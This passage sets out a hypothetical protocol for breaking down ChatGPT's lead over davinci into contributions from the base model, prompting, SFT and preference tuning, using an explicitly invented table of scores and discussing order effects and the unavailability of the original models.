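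The tester would collect perhaps 2,000 requests from real users and set aside 500 for choosing prompts and decoding settings. Each of the four models would answer the other 1,500 twice, once with the plain request and default settings, and once with the best prompt and settings found for that model. Experts who didn't know which model wrote an answer would mark whether it did what the user asked. The results in the table are invented.

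| Model | Plain request | Best prompt and settings |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | 14% | 44% |
| ChatGPT's base model | 23% | 63% |
| The same base after SFT | 62% | 69% |
| ChatGPT | 73% | 71% |

With a plain request, the gap between davinci and ChatGPT is 59 points. One way to divide it is to make four changes in order. Changing the base model adds 9 points, improving the prompt adds 40, replacing the prompted base model with the SFT model and a plain request subtracts 1, and preference tuning adds 11.

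The −1 is SFT's effect when the better prompt is already in use. Without that prompt, SFT would have added 39 points, so in this example it gives users roughly the same benefit without their having to write the better prompt. Adding the separate gains from SFT and the prompt would therefore give a total far larger than the real gap.

The order of the changes also affects how much each one appears to contribute. If the tester improves davinci's prompt before changing the base model, the prompt contributes 30 points and the new base 19, because a good prompt helps the newer model more. Neither order is more correct, so the tester should report the results for both, or their average.

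In the ability test, the gap is only 27 points. The new base contributes 19 of them, SFT 6 and preference tuning 2. Results from the same four models therefore support both the claim that ChatGPT's advantage came mostly from making abilities easier to use and the claim that most of its extra ability came from a better base. With 1,500 requests, the margin of error on a 2-point difference would be about 3 points if the models had answered different requests, so preference tuning's contribution might be zero.

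Nobody outside OpenAI can now run this protocol on the original models.

| Part of the gap | Closest models OpenAI offered | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| New base | davinci and code-davinci-002 | OpenAI has shut down both, and never named ChatGPT's exact base |
| Prompt | the same two | nobody can try new prompts on them |
| SFT | text-davinci-002, trained with FeedME | OpenAI never offered ChatGPT's SFT stage separately |
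| Preference tuning | text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 | OpenAI has shut down both, and they may differ in other ways |

Researchers can still re-score saved outputs, for example by correcting for length or having experts check the facts. But saved outputs can't show what davinci would have written with a better prompt or on its hundredth attempt, so researchers can't use them for most of the ability column. For SFT and preference tuning, the best substitute is a family such as Olmo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage.
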